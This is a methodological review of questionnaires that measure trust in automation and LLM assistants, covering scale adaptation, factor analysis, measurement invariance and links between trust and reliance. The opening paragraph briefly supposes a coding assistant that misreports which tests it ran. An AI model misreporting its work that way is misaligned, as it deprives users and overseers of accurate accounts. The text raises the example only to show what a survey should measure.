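"Integrity" and "security" are poor fits for a questionnaire about a coding assistant because both words have technical meanings in software. An assistant could preserve a database's integrity and still misreport which tests it had run. If the company wants to measure honesty, it can write a new statement about whether the assistant reports its work accurately, but it would need to test that statement like any other new one.

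The statement about familiarity would bias the comparison between the two versions, because programmers will be less familiar with the new one. Their trust scores would fall even if they trusted it just as much. Used as a background question instead, the statement helps the company compare new users with experienced ones.

Statistics alone won't always reveal a badly fitting statement. In *Understanding dimensions of trust in AI through quantitative cognition*, people rated whether AI technology "keeps its promises and fulfils its commitments". The statement had a loading of 0.87, although it is unclear what an AI's promises are. A high loading shows that people answered the statement much as they answered the others on the same factor, which they may have done because they weren't sure what it meant. Zhou and colleagues' questionnaire includes a statement about whether people would use "the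 hospital/clinic backing these technologies", which doesn't fit a general chatbot because no clinic backs it.

**Interviewing a few users.** The company asks six programmers to complete the questionnaire aloud and explain each answer. Suppose two of them give a 6 to the statement about wariness because they check all code carefully, including their colleagues'. A third has been rating the suggestions for single lines instead of the intended target. The company can prevent this confusion by repeating the target in every statement. It also needs to drop the statement about wariness or reword it, for example as "I am more wary of the assistant's changes than of a colleague's", although the answer would then depend on the colleague. For the pilot, the company keeps the original statement and plans to analyze the results with and without it.

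Forty programmers then complete the questionnaire on their own as a pilot. The company looks for statements that people skip and for answers that cluster at one end of the scale. If 34 of the 40 give the lowest answer to the statement about deception, their answers to it don't show any differences between them, but the statement may still be worth keeping in case the new version of the tool behaves worse.

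A "not applicable" option would also show which statements don't fit. Saito and Yamada (2026), in *Performance Trust in AI Reduces Cognitive Workload*, offered one when they asked 23 employees to rate an image generator on eight qualities, including whether it was "meticulous". The option is most useful in a pilot, because in the main survey two people who skip different statements have averages based on different questions.

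**Testing the factor structure.** The eight remaining statements form two groups of four. A model with two correlated factors has 17 quantities to estimate (eight loadings, eight error variances and one correlation), so the rule of twenty people per quantity requires 340 people. The company surveys 350 programmers in each office. It compares this model with a one-factor model and checks whether answers to "dependable" and "reliable" correlate more strongly than the factors can explain.

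Saito and Yamada's study shows why a smaller survey would not have been enough. They used Malle and Ullman's questionnaire, which separates reliability from competence, but a model with a factor for each gave unstable results. They suggest that people may form a single overall impression of a system's performance. That may be true, but their 23 participants were far too few to decide between one factor and two.

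**Checking measurement invariance.** The Osaka office answers in Japanese, so the company has to check that the translated statements work the same way. Factor analysis treats each answer as

answer = intercept + loading × factor + error

where the factor is the person's trust or distrust, and the intercept is the expected answer when that factor is at zero. The company fits three models in turn. The loosest requires only that the same statements belong to the same factors in both offices. The next also makes the loadings equal, so that a given increase in trust raises the answer by the same amount. The strictest makes the intercepts equal too. Researchers commonly accept a stricter model if it lowers the CFI by no more than 0.01.

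Suppose the Japanese word for "wary" is milder than the English one, so people in Osaka rate that statement one point higher than equally distrustful people in Toronto. The statement's intercept then differs between the languages, and the average of the four distrust statements is 0.25 points too high in Osaka. The company can't use this average to compare distrust between the offices, but it can still compare the change in each office after the update, as long as the loadings are equal and the shift stays the same over time. To check this, it has to test invariance between the two surveys as well as between the two languages.

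**Scoring and reporting.** The company averages the four trust statements and the four distrust statements separately, without reverse coding. A programmer who gives 6, 5, 5 and 6 to the trust statements has a trust score of 5.5. If she gives 1, 2 and 2 to the statements about deception, suspicion and harm but 5 to the one about wariness, her distrust score is 2.5, compared with 1.7 if wariness is left out. If many programmers showed a gap this large, the company would have a good reason to drop the wariness statement, provided it did so for both versions of the assistant.

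The company's report should give the exact wording and order of the statements, the answer labels and every change from the original scale. It should state the assistant's version and the survey dates, because a supplier may update the model without changing the product's name. It should also include the factor loadings, the fit indices, the reliability of each score and the number of people who chose each answer. With this information, another company could repeat the survey or decide that the questionnaire doesn't suit its own tool.

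### Scores from different answer formats

The company might want to compare its results with a published study that used five answers instead of seven. A common way to do this is to rescale each score to run from 0 to 1:

rescaled score = (x − 1)/(k − 1)

Here x is the score and k is the number of answer options. For example, *Feasibility of a multimodal AI-based clinical assessment platform in emergency care* reports an average of 3.92 for general trust on Körber's five-point questionnaire, which becomes 0.73. In McGrath's first test of the short form, the good phone-plan assistant scored 5.22 out of 7, which becomes 0.70. These similar values don't necessarily mean that people trusted the two systems about equally.

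The formula aligns the ends of the scales but not the meanings of the answers between them. On an agreement scale, the middle answer means that the person neither agrees nor disagrees. On the Jian scale, which runs from "not at all" to "extremely", it means a moderate amount of trust. The formula converts both to 0.5, so a neutral answer gets the same score as a mildly favourable one.

The gap can be even wider with other formats. Schaefer's questionnaire about robots, reprinted in *Supplementary Materials for "How to Study Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?"*, asks what percentage of the time a robot will be reliable. A programmer who finds that her coding assistant is right nine times out of ten would answer 90%, or 0.9. She might give it only a 5 for reliability on the Jian scale, because she loses an hour to each mistake. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, that 5 becomes 0.67, though her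 opinion of the assistant is the same.

Even when two questionnaires use the same answer format, their scores aren't comparable if the statements differ. McGrath and colleagues randomly assigned people to the full scale or the short form, both with answers from 1 to 7. Readers of the story about the badly performing assistant averaged 3.45 on the full scale and 2.66 on the short form. Given the group sizes and the spread of answers, this difference is too large to attribute to chance. The reversed distrust statements probably raised the full-scale average, as they did for the four AI videos.

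A researcher who needs to convert scores can give both questionnaires to the same people, in random order, and estimate how the answers correspond. The conversion would apply only to similar people and systems. Without such data, it is safer to compare the change within each study, measured in standard deviations, than to compare the averages. Even then, the same change looks larger in a study whose participants all have similar opinions.

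### Systems that rarely fail

The tests of the Jian scale on AI used obvious failures, such as a phone plan without reception. The company needs to separate a good coding assistant from a slightly better one, whose mistakes are rare and hard to spot. Vereschak and colleagues cite evidence that studies of trust should use systems with accuracy of at least 60% to 70%, since less accurate ones mostly produce distrust. They add that even 80% would be too low in medicine. A capable coding assistant is far above this threshold, so the difficulty is in telling high levels of trust apart.

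If many programmers already give the highest answer, their scores can't rise any further, which researchers call a ceiling effect. Suppose 40% of them answer 7 to every trust statement about the old version, and the new version raises everyone else's score by half a point. The average rises by only 0.3, even if the first group also trusts the assistant more than before. The averages in McGrath's studies stayed near 5 even for the good applications, so they show little about how the scale behaves near its maximum.

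The people answering may also have little evidence to judge by. Suppose programmers notice a mistake in 2% of the old version's changes and 1% of the new version's. After 50 changes each, about 36% of those using the old version and 60% of those using the new one will have noticed no mistakes. These people have had the same experience, so their answers to any questionnaire couldn't show which version they used. The trust score would also rise in the same way if the new version made just as many mistakes but they were harder to find.

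Small differences also take large samples to detect. A study with 45 people in each group, like McGrath's, has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. Having the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 would take nearly 400 people per group. If the same people rate both versions and their two ratings correlate at 0.7, about 120 people in total are enough. The company should therefore have each programmer rate both versions. Half should start with the new version, so that the company can separate the effect of the update from the effect of practice.

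An adapted scale can also add statements that are harder to agree with fully. A programmer who gives 7 to "I can trust the assistant's changes" may give only 4 when the statement specifies code that handles payments. The more specific statement leaves room for scores to rise if the assistant improves, and it matches how programmers decide what to delegate.

Finally, the company can test the questionnaire on small failures before relying on it. It could show groups of programmers the same twenty changes, with zero, one, two or four mistakes depending on the group, and point out each mistake after they have reviewed the change. If trust scores are lower with four mistakes than with one, but no lower with one than with none, the company has learned roughly how small a difference the questionnaire can detect. It would then know not to treat an unchanged score after the update as proof that the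 new version is no better.

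## 2024–2026: questionnaires written for AI and language models

From 2024 onwards, several teams wrote new questionnaires for AI, and especially for large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They did so because rewording the Jian scale for a newer system, such as a coding assistant, changes what its statements refer to but doesn't add the qualities it lacks. None of its twelve statements is about whether a machine seems caring or keeps its users' data private. Nobody has reason to ask this about an engine alarm, which doesn't talk, has one job and learns nothing about the pilot, but a chatbot may discuss both a user's divorce and her tax return, and its maker may store the conversations.

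### The case for new statements

Shang, Hsieh and Shah (2024), in *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively*, argue that research on trust in AI has concentrated on the machine's competence and neglected users' feelings, which matter more when the machine can respond to them. Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues, in *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness in large language models*, add that language models sound as authoritative as experts, which blurs the line between informing people and persuading them.

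Researchers disagree about what the older questionnaires leave out. Yankouskaya and colleagues argue that these questionnaires measure trust and that hardly any measure perceived trustworthiness. Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust in AI-Generated Health Advice (TAIGHA) Scale and Short Version (TAIGHA-S)*, developed a scale for health advice, where following or rejecting a chatbot's suggestion can have clinical consequences. In the version published in 2026, they criticize existing instruments for covering only perceived trustworthiness and trust in generic technology. Their criticism is more accurate, since many of the older statements, such as "The system is reliable", express beliefs about a machine's qualities.

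The older scales also address emotion more than advocates of new ones suggest. In 2000, Madsen and Gregor wrote statements about users' attachment to advice programs, and two of the new questionnaires borrow from those statements. Privacy is a clearer gap in the older scales than emotion.

### Twenty-seven pairs of adjectives

Shang and colleagues built a semantic differential scale, in which people rate a machine between two opposite adjectives, such as "dishonest" and "honest". They took 56 adjectives from earlier models of trust that separate cognitive trust, based on judgment, from affective trust, based on feeling. They then removed synonyms and added opposites to get 33 pairs. In an online survey, 151 people each read two short scenarios about a human or AI assistant, such as a health adviser or a study tutor, and rated each assistant on five-point scales.

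The analysis produced two factors, which correlated at 0.78. Shang and colleagues removed six pairs that didn't belong clearly to either factor, leaving 18 cognitive pairs and 9 affective ones. The cognitive pairs cover reliability, competence, understandability and honesty. The affective pairs include "apathetic" to "empathetic", "ignoring" to "caring" and "impatient" to "patient". Cronbach's alpha was 0.98 for the cognitive pairs and 0.96 for the affective ones, high enough to suggest that many of the pairs are redundant.

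This format has no statements to agree with, so a tendency to agree with everything can't inflate the score. But like the single score on the Jian scale, it treats trust and distrust as opposites, so someone who finds a chatbot honest about its sources but dishonest about its mistakes can only choose a point in the middle.

The evidence for the two factors is weaker than the fit statistics suggest, because Shang and colleagues seem to have tested the longer list of pairs on the same answers that had suggested the factors. Their confirmatory analysis gave a CFI of 0.92 and an RMSEA of 0.08 with a standard estimation method, and a perfect fit with a method designed for ordinal answers. However, the analysis has 494 degrees of freedom, the number for a two-factor model of all 33 pairs, while the final 27 would give 323. The chi-square and RMSEA also imply about 300 sets of ratings, which matches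 the 302 from the first survey and not the 88 from the follow-up study that reports the analysis.

In the follow-up study, 44 people read two chatbots' replies to someone who felt lonely. ChatGPT wrote both sets of replies, one meant to inspire affective trust and the other meant not to. The warmer chatbot scored 0.95 points higher on the affective pairs and 0.80 higher on the cognitive ones. Warmth may have made it seem more competent, or people may reasonably have thought that a warm reply is better advice for a lonely person.

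In a third study, with 168 people, Shang and colleagues varied a chatbot's warmth and competence separately, in conversations about a Wi-Fi fault and a personal conflict. Warmth raised overall trust mainly when the chatbot seemed less competent. They warn that designers could use warmth to win trust that a system doesn't deserve, which Lee and See would call overtrust. Affective ratings also helped to predict overall trust, while ratings on Malle and Ullman's moral items did not. But the conversations were not written to vary honesty, so the moral items had little chance of predicting trust.

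### Closeness and reliance

In *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models*, De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025) wrote eight statements for the Trust-In-LLMs Index, which later work also calls the Trust in Large Language Models Instrument. Like Shang and colleagues, they started from Daniel McAllister's distinction between cognitive and affective trust in coworkers. They surveyed 1,000 Americans in 2024 on a five-point scale and analyzed the answers of the 521 who had used an LLM. They used half of these answers for an exploratory analysis and the other half for a confirmatory one.

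Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026), in *Talk2AI*, gave the same eight statements to Italians and tested the structure on 701 people who had heard of such models. The two teams kept different statements:

| Statement, shortened | American analysis | Italian analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Feels at ease with LLMs and shares ideas freely | Dropped | Kept |
| Would feel dismay if the interactions suddenly stopped | Closeness | Kept |
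| Expects a caring response to worries about wellbeing | Closeness | Kept |
| Invests plenty of time in improving prompts | Closeness | Kept |
| LLMs are competent and precise, without invented facts | Dropped | Kept |
| Can rely on LLMs not to create work by being careless | Reliance | Kept |
| Trusts the results overall but always has the last word | Reliance | Dropped |
| Trusts LLMs more than other people | Reliance | Kept |

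The American model, with three statements for closeness and three for reliance, fitted very well (CFI 0.995, RMSEA 0.046). But its two factors correlated at 0.94, so each accounts for about 88% of the variation in the other. At the exploratory stage, De Duro and colleagues had cited a correlation below 0.85 between the factors as one reason to keep both. They also point out that cognitive flexibility, the ability to adapt one's thinking, correlated with reliance but not with closeness. However, the correlation with reliance was only 0.07, too small to support a distinction between the factors.

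In the Italian data, a one-factor model fitted seven statements just as well (CFI 0.998, RMSEA 0.043). The two analyses used different languages and different sets of statements, so they don't show how many factors there are. Until a study does, using a single score is safer.

Carrillo and colleagues also checked whether the questionnaire worked the same way over four weekly sessions. Making the intercepts equal across sessions lowered the CFI by only 0.010, within the usual limit. However, the starting model already fit poorly, with a CFI of 0.89 and an RMSEA of 0.11, so the small drop is weak evidence that the questionnaire worked the same way each week.

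The American survey also compared users with the 479 people who had never used an LLM. On the six final statements, where totals can range from 6 to 30, users averaged 14.6 and non-users 7.4. De Duro and colleagues interpret this as a difference in trust, but the wording of the statements partly explains it. Some are about spending time on prompts or missing conversations with a chatbot, which people who have never used one can't do.

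### Eight qualities of a person's main model

Yankouskaya and colleagues started from TrustLLM, a framework published in 2024 that engineers use to test language models. Its eight qualities, drawn from more than 600 studies, are truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, transparency, accountability and machine ethics. Researchers have used it to test 16 models on more than 30 datasets. Yankouskaya's team turned each quality into one statement about the respondent's "primary LLM", the model they use most, and reworded machine ethics as compliance with laws.

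In a survey of 752 British users (average age 29), the eight statements formed a single factor with an alpha of 0.90, and the questionnaire worked the same way for men and women. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (Tran, El-Haj and colleagues, 2026) says that people answer from 0 ("Not at all") to 10 ("Completely"), and reports an alpha of 0.88 when the questionnaire was used with 386 people in Spain.

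The questionnaire's wording doesn't quite match its purpose. Yankouskaya and colleagues insist on separating beliefs about a model from willingness to rely on it, but the statements that Tran and colleagues reprint begin "I trust my primary LLM will", followed by a quality such as accuracy. Tran and colleagues also call the total a "trust score". A statement such as "My primary LLM is factually accurate" would express the belief without mentioning trust.

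Users also have much better evidence about some of the qualities than others. A user can check whether a chatbot gave the right date for a battle, but not how the company stores her messages. Her answer about privacy probably reflects the company's reputation or what she has read in the news. This may help explain why eight such different qualities form one factor, since people who have to guess about most of them may rely on a general impression.

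The link with engineering tests is still valuable, because Lee and See wanted researchers to compare trust with what a machine can do. If a model became much better at protecting data but its users' privacy ratings didn't change, the users' beliefs would be out of date. Because the questionnaire has only one statement per quality, these comparisons should use averages over many people.

Asking people about their main model also creates a selection problem, because people tend to choose a model they already think well of. Average scores will probably be higher than if everyone rated a randomly assigned model. The question covers everything the model does, so the score can't show that a user trusts her chatbot with recipes but not with medicine.

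### Autonomy and institutions in medical AI

In *Human and AI Trust*, Larasati, De Liddo and Motta (2025) built a questionnaire for non-experts who use medical AI. They drew six qualities from earlier research. Five match Madsen and Gregor's dimensions, and the sixth is helpfulness. After reading a story about an AI that detects breast cancer, a focus group of eight people suggested two more. User autonomy means that patients can control the system and make their own decisions. Institutional credibility means that a reputable organisation made the system and a regulator has checked it.

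Seven experts helped cut 40 statements to 16, two for each quality. Nine members of the public then explained in their own words what the statements meant. One person took "appropriate methods" to mean ethical methods, and another took it to mean methods that get the job done. Several people thought "my style" referred to their lifestyle, and "vendors" made one person think of food. The team changed "my style" and "vendors" but kept "appropriate methods" in the final version.

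In the main survey, 300 online workers watched a two-minute video about a health app and answered on a seven-point scale. An eight-factor model fitted well (CFI 0.987, RMSEA 0.046), and a one-factor model fitted badly (CFI 0.836, RMSEA 0.138). This comparison shows that people distinguished more than one quality, but not that they distinguished eight. Reliability and helpfulness correlated at 0.94, reliability and technical competence at 0.90, and faith and institutional credibility at 0.87. A model that merged these factors might have fitted nearly as well, but Larasati and colleagues tested only the one-factor and eight-factor models.

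Respondents also had little basis for some answers because they had only watched a video of the app. One of the autonomy statements is about feeling in control while using the system's functions, which most of them presumably had to imagine. A study in which patients use the app could produce different correlations, particularly for autonomy.

### When benevolence and integrity merge

The Choung scale, published in 2023, has eleven statements about an AI. Its designers based the statements on competence, integrity and benevolence, the three qualities in Mayer and colleagues' model, but their exploratory analysis found only two factors. They called competence "functionality trust" and combined integrity and benevolence as "human-like trust".

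In *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) tested both structures on 403 Americans, who answered on a seven-point scale.

| Model | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|
| Three factors | 0.957 | 0.107 |
| Two factors | 0.955 | 0.106 |
| Two factors, with a link between two similar statements | 0.978 | 0.076 |

The first two models fit almost equally well, but in the three-factor model benevolence and integrity correlated at 0.97, so Liu and colleagues kept two factors. The model in the last row fit better because it allowed extra overlap between two statements about caring for people's wellbeing and being concerned about their problems.

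The result matters for the framework because Lee and See matched process with integrity and purpose with benevolence. If people don't distinguish a machine's integrity from its benevolence, a process scale built on integrity and a purpose scale built on benevolence will produce nearly the same score.

Process and purpose may still be distinct, because most questionnaires measure process with statements about understanding. In the medical survey, understandability had the weakest correlations with the other qualities, including 0.48 with faith and 0.55 with institutional credibility. People can evidently separate understanding how a system works from believing in it or considering its makers reputable. Designers who want distinct process and purpose scores should therefore measure process through understanding rather than integrity.

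The two scales also group integrity differently. In Shang and colleagues' analysis, "honest" and "fair" joined competence and reliability in the cognitive factor, while "caring" was in the affective one. The Choung scale groups integrity with benevolence. If an intervention raises "affective" trust in one study and "human-like" trust in another, the two scores may not cover the same qualities.

The people in Liu's study had only read a paragraph about an invented model, so their ratings of its integrity and benevolence may both have come from a general feeling about the company. A better test would show people chatbots that have one trait but not the other. One chatbot could admit that it recommends its maker's products for profit, which is honest but not benevolent. Another could tell a nervous student that her weak essay is excellent, which is kind but dishonest. If ratings of integrity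 and benevolence were still correlated, the case for merging them would be much stronger.

The same study provides good evidence that people separate a machine's ability from its makers' motives. Half the participants read that the model was American and half that it was Chinese, with the description otherwise identical. The Chinese label lowered human-like trust by 0.26 standard deviations but left functionality trust unchanged, with a Bayes factor of 20 in favour of no difference. A purpose score should reflect the makers' motives in this way, but on the Chancey scale, purpose ratings fell most for a robot that couldn't lift a block.

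### What recurs, and what measures something else

The table compares the new questionnaires with Lee and See's three bases of trust. The last column lists content that fits none of them.

| Questionnaire | Performance | Process | Purpose | Other content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shang | Reliable, competent | Understandable, transparent, but in the same factor as performance | Caring, altruistic | Cordial, patient |
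| De Duro, six-item version | Not careless | None | Caring response to worries | Dismay, time spent on prompts, last word, comparison with people |
| Yankouskaya | Truthfulness, robustness | Transparency | None directly | Safety, fairness, privacy, accountability, law |
| Larasati | Reliability, competence, helpfulness | Understandability | Institutional credibility, in part | Faith, attachment, autonomy |
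| Choung | Functionality trust | Integrity, merged with benevolence | Benevolence | None |

Every questionnaire measures performance. Most also measure something close to purpose, usually as warmth or care and seldom as what the designers intended. Only the medical questionnaire has a separate score for process. The topics added to Lee and See's three are privacy, accountability, autonomy and regulation, which concern the organisations and rules around a machine as much as the machine itself.

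Several statements on De Duro and colleagues' list seem to measure something other than trust. For example, agreement with "I tend to trust LLMs more than other people" also depends on how much the respondent trusts people. Someone who rates her trust in a chatbot at 3 out of 10 and in her neighbours at 2 should agree, while someone who rates them at 8 and 9 should disagree, although she trusts the chatbot far more than the first person does.

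The statement about prompts measures effort, and a user may work hard on her prompts because she doesn't trust the model to understand a simple request. The statement about having the last word describes caution, which is compatible with high or low trust. De Duro and colleagues suspect that people responded only to its opening words about trusting the results.

Dismay at losing access is closer to dependence than to trust. Tran and colleagues describe other questionnaires that treat discomfort without AI as a symptom of dependency. The dependency scale they tested includes unease about making decisions without the model. Coşkun Aslan, Uncular and colleagues (2026) translated this scale into Turkish in *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model Dependency Scale*. Larasati and colleagues also had reason to question such items. When 53 people rated the importance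 of 18 statements, the only one they considered unimportant was about a sense of loss, with an average of 3.0 out of 7. A similar phrase remained in the final questionnaire.

Of the six statements in the American version, this leaves two that clearly concern what a person expects from the model, the ones about care and careless work. The team had dropped the statements about feeling at ease and about competence because each was tied to both factors. Shang and colleagues removed the pairs for "sincere", "benevolent" and "well-intentioned" for the same reason. Removing such items is standard practice for separating factors, but it makes the factors look more distinct and can remove some of the best items. If both factors are kinds of trust, an item tied to both may be the one closest to trust in general.

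### New content or comparable scores

Scores from a new questionnaire can't be compared directly with those from two decades of studies that used the Jian scale. This is a limited loss, because many of those studies altered the scale's statements. Scores from new questionnaires aren't necessarily comparable with each other either. Within about a year, the Trust-In-LLMs Index had a six-statement version with two scores and a seven-statement version with one. Larasati and colleagues say that trust researchers can't compare their results, but they also introduce another questionnaire.

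Statements tailored to current tools may also become outdated quickly. If future chatbots need less careful prompting, people will spend less time on their prompts, and their scores will fall even if they trust the new models more. A general statement such as "I can trust the system" will still make sense however the system works.

The best arguments for adding new questions to trust questionnaires are about particular uses. A researcher studying a chatbot that comforts lonely people needs to know whether it seems caring, and the Jian scale doesn't measure that. A hospital introducing a diagnostic app has good reason to ask whether patients believe that a regulator has checked it. A software company comparing two versions of a coding assistant probably doesn't need to ask about either.

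Researchers who need new content can keep much of the comparability by adding the three-statement short form of the Jian scale and scoring it separately. Putting it first keeps questions about privacy or loneliness from influencing the general rating. With separate scores, researchers can also test whether people who believe a chatbot protects their data trust it more.

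## Whether trust ratings predict reliance

A company that surveys trust in its coding assistant usually wants to know how its programmers will use it, such as whether they will hand over more work if scores rise after an update. Ratings could help predict this in two ways. People who give higher ratings might rely on the assistant more than their colleagues do, or each person might rely on it more when her own rating rises. The evidence is better for changes within one person than for differences between people.

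### Trust minus self-confidence

Lee and Moray's 1994 study came from the experiments in Lee's dissertation. Operators of the simulated milk plant rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in their own manual control, and their use of the automation followed the difference between the two ratings. As Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, point out, use also depended on how much the operator had used the automation before and on a personal bias for or against it. A simplified version of the model is

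U(t) = a × U(t − 1) + b × (T − S) + c

where U is the percentage of a trial that the operator spends on automatic, T is her trust, S is her self-confidence and c is her bias. Suppose that people rate trust and self-confidence from 1 to 10, and that a is 0.5, b is 5 and c is 25 for everyone. Three operators whose ratings stay the same would settle at these levels:

| Operator | Trust | Self-confidence | Difference | Time on automatic |
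|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 7 | 5 | 2 | 70% |
| Eli | 7 | 9 | −2 | 30% |
| Fay | 4 | 2 | 2 | 70% |

Dana and Eli trust the automation equally, but Dana uses it more than twice as much. Fay trusts it less than Eli does but uses it more, so a researcher who had asked only about trust would have predicted the wrong order of use.

The full equation fitted the operators' behaviour well, but part of that fit must come from previous use and personal bias. An operator who ran the last trial on automatic will probably do so again, whatever trust rating she gives. Lee also found that the biases corresponded to operators' general attitudes towards automation, so a measure of propensity to trust might explain some of the behaviour that trust ratings don't.

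Gao and Lee turned the idea into a model of single decisions. An operator's preference for automatic control is her trust minus her self-confidence, and she changes mode only when this preference crosses a threshold. In their simulations, they set the threshold at 0.27 on a scale where full capability is 1. Trust again changes gradually, and in the simulations it moved halfway at each step towards what the operator currently believed the automation could do.

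Suppose an operator starts on automatic with trust of 0.8 and self-confidence of 0.6, and ignore random variation. A fault lowers her belief in the automation to 0.2, and her trust falls to 0.5, then 0.35, then 0.275. Her preference passes the threshold for taking manual control only at the third step, when it reaches −0.325. If someone repairs the fault and she learns of it, her trust climbs back towards 0.8, but her preference can't rise above 0.2, so she stays on manual. She therefore uses automatic control before the fault and manual control long after it, even though her trust is about 0.8 both times.

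The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variation in how much 24 people used the automation in a simulated juice plant. However, Gao and Lee chose some of the parameter values to fit these data, and they calculated trust from the faults rather than from people's ratings. The fit therefore supports the theory more than it supports any questionnaire.

In *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Patton (2023) tested the theory with people who could switch an aid on or off. In a simulated warehouse, 155 students matched package codes and dispatched trucks as they filled. After trying the task with and without an alert that was right 13 times out of 15, they twice chose whether to use it. Students who never chose the alert trusted it less than the others did, but those who chose it twice trusted it no more than those who chose it once. All three groups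 differed from one another in self-confidence and in the gap between self-confidence and trust.

The students gave these ratings after making their choices, so some who had declined the alert may have rated their own skill highly to justify the decision. Patton's next experiment, in which 50 people tried to spot hostile ships on a screen, gave weaker support. Use of the aid correlated at 0.25 with trust and at 0.27 with trust minus self-confidence, and neither correlation was statistically significant. Subtracting self-confidence barely improved the prediction, although it makes sense in theory. Some people with high trust and low self-confidence never used the aid.

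### False alarms, misses and risk

People can depend on an alarm in two ways. In this research, compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance, in a narrow sense, means not acting while it is silent. Some researchers had proposed that compliance reflects trust in the alarm's signals, while reliance reflects a separate trust in its silence. Chancey and colleagues tested this idea in the flight simulation for which they adapted the Chancey scale.

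All 88 participants used both a more reliable and a less reliable alarm system. For some participants, most of the systems' errors were false alarms, and for others most were missed faults. Each participant was also in either a high-risk or a low-risk group. False alarms affected compliance but not reliance, while misses affected reliance but not compliance.

The team then used mediation analysis to test whether these effects came about through changes in trust. Suppose extra false alarms lower trust by 2 points and, among people with equally unreliable alarms, each additional point of trust is associated with 6 percentage points more compliance. Lower trust then accounts for a 12-percentage-point fall in compliance. If compliance fell by 20 percentage points in total, the other 8 had some other cause, for example that people had learned to wait for a second siren.

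False alarms affected compliance through trust. A Bayesian version of the analysis favoured the conclusion that misses did not affect reliance through trust. Chancey and colleagues therefore reject the idea of two kinds of trust. They argue that trust affects behaviour when a person faces an obvious choice and stands to lose something. A pilot has to decide how to respond to a siren, but can keep flying without making a decision when the alarm is silent. The difference may also arise because people notice false alarms more easily than missed faults.

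In the high-risk group, however, false alarms affected reliance indirectly through people's ratings of process, and affected compliance through their ratings of purpose. Neither indirect effect appeared in the low-risk group. False alarms had no detectable overall effect on reliance, but they could still affect it through trust if another influence pushed the other way. The role of purpose is less surprising, because those ratings measure faith, and a person with more faith in an alarm is more likely to act on it even after it has been wrong.

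The experiment had two types of error and two levels of risk, with only about 22 people in each combination, so the exception is tentative. Chancey (2016), in *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence*, analyzed the same experiment in more detail and found a sequence in which false alarms changed performance ratings, then the other bases of trust, and finally behaviour. But all three ratings came from one questionnaire, so the sequence comes from the model rather than from the timing of the answers.

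Also, the experiment varied the alarms, not trust itself. Frustration with a noisy alarm could lower both trust ratings and compliance, which would make trust look like the cause of the lower compliance. Chancey (2013) had concluded in an earlier thesis, *The Role of Trust as a Mediator Between System Characteristics*, that other mediators might predict people's responses better than trust.

### The average correlation

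Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that recorded both trust ratings and behaviour. They found a low average correlation, so people with higher trust in a system don't necessarily use it more. An earlier version of the review, in Patton's dissertation, lists the individual correlations between trust and use, compliance or reliance, which ranged from −0.23 to 0.71 and averaged 0.15. At that average, trust accounts for about 2% of the variation in behaviour between people.

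Chance error in the measures explains little of why the correlation is so weak. If trust scores had a reliability of 0.9 and the behavioural measure had a reliability of 0.7, correcting for both would raise the correlation only to 0.19. The true correlation could be even lower if weaker results went unreported. For example, one of the studies reported a significant correlation between trust and reliance but gave no figure for the non-significant correlation between trust and compliance.

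The average also depends heavily on one study. Half of the observations in Patton's table come from Chien and colleagues, and without them the average, weighted by sample size, is about 0.10. For Muir and Moray's well-known link between trust and use, the table lists correlations of −0.16 and 0.71, each from six operators. With so few people, the usual 95% confidence interval around 0.71 runs from −0.24 to 0.97.

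The three correlations from Lee and Moray's 1992 study are all slightly negative, at −0.17 to −0.23. They are compatible with Lee and Moray's later finding that use follows trust minus self-confidence, because more trusting operators can use automation less than others do even if each operator's use falls as trust falls. Suppose a fault lowers one operator's trust from 8 to 5 and her use of the automation from 40% to 10%, and lowers another operator's trust from 5 to 2 and his use from 90% to 60%. The first operator trusts the automation more than the second but uses it less, both before and after the fault, perhaps because she is much more confident of her own ability.

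A correlation across people who all use the same system also leaves out the effect of the system's quality. Patton and Wickens found that when experimenters made automation more reliable, both trust ratings and use rose, although ratings rose twice as fast. (That comparison depends on how one equates a point on a rating scale with a change in use.) A higher average score after an update may therefore indicate that people will use a tool more, even if individual scores are almost useless for predicting who will.

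Not every study finds a weak link. Drzakowski had 253 students search X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives, and they could use an automatic screener. Trust in the screener significantly affected whether they used it and whether they monitored it for errors. The larger literature on what makes people trust automation can't show whether trust predicts reliance. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016), for example, drew on thirty studies, but it covers the causes of trust and not its effects on behaviour.

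Patton suggests that researchers who want a behavioural sign of trust should record how often people look at the automation. People who trusted the automation more checked it less, with an average correlation of −0.31. That average comes from only two studies, one with 35 people and Muir and Moray's with six. It leaves out a third study, in which people had to click for extra information and those who trusted the system more clicked more often (a correlation of 0.35). Lee's dissertation does provide some support for Patton's suggestion, since its operators monitored automation more often when they distrusted it.

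### Recent studies of pilots and AI advice

*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), a study by the US Army's aeromedical laboratory, compared questionnaire scores with a computer log of what people did. Seventeen military aviators handled four tasks at once in a simulator. They could hand any of the tasks to automation that was 70% or 90% reliable, either on their own initiative or when a drop in their performance triggered a prompt. They completed the Jian scale after each of four five-minute trials.

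The aviators' trust scores predicted neither how long they left the automation on nor whether they followed its prompts. The type of task mattered much more. They chose to hand over resource management in 59 of 68 cases and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. They were also more likely to follow a prompt when they reported a higher workload. The automation's reliability made no detectable difference to how much they used it.

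Seventeen people are too few to rule out a weak link between trust ratings and reliance. A study would need about 350 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.15. The questionnaire also matched the behaviour poorly, because it gave one score for the automation as a whole while the log recorded each task separately. Ranes and colleagues still have good reason to warn that trust scores alone are not enough to predict what aviators will do.

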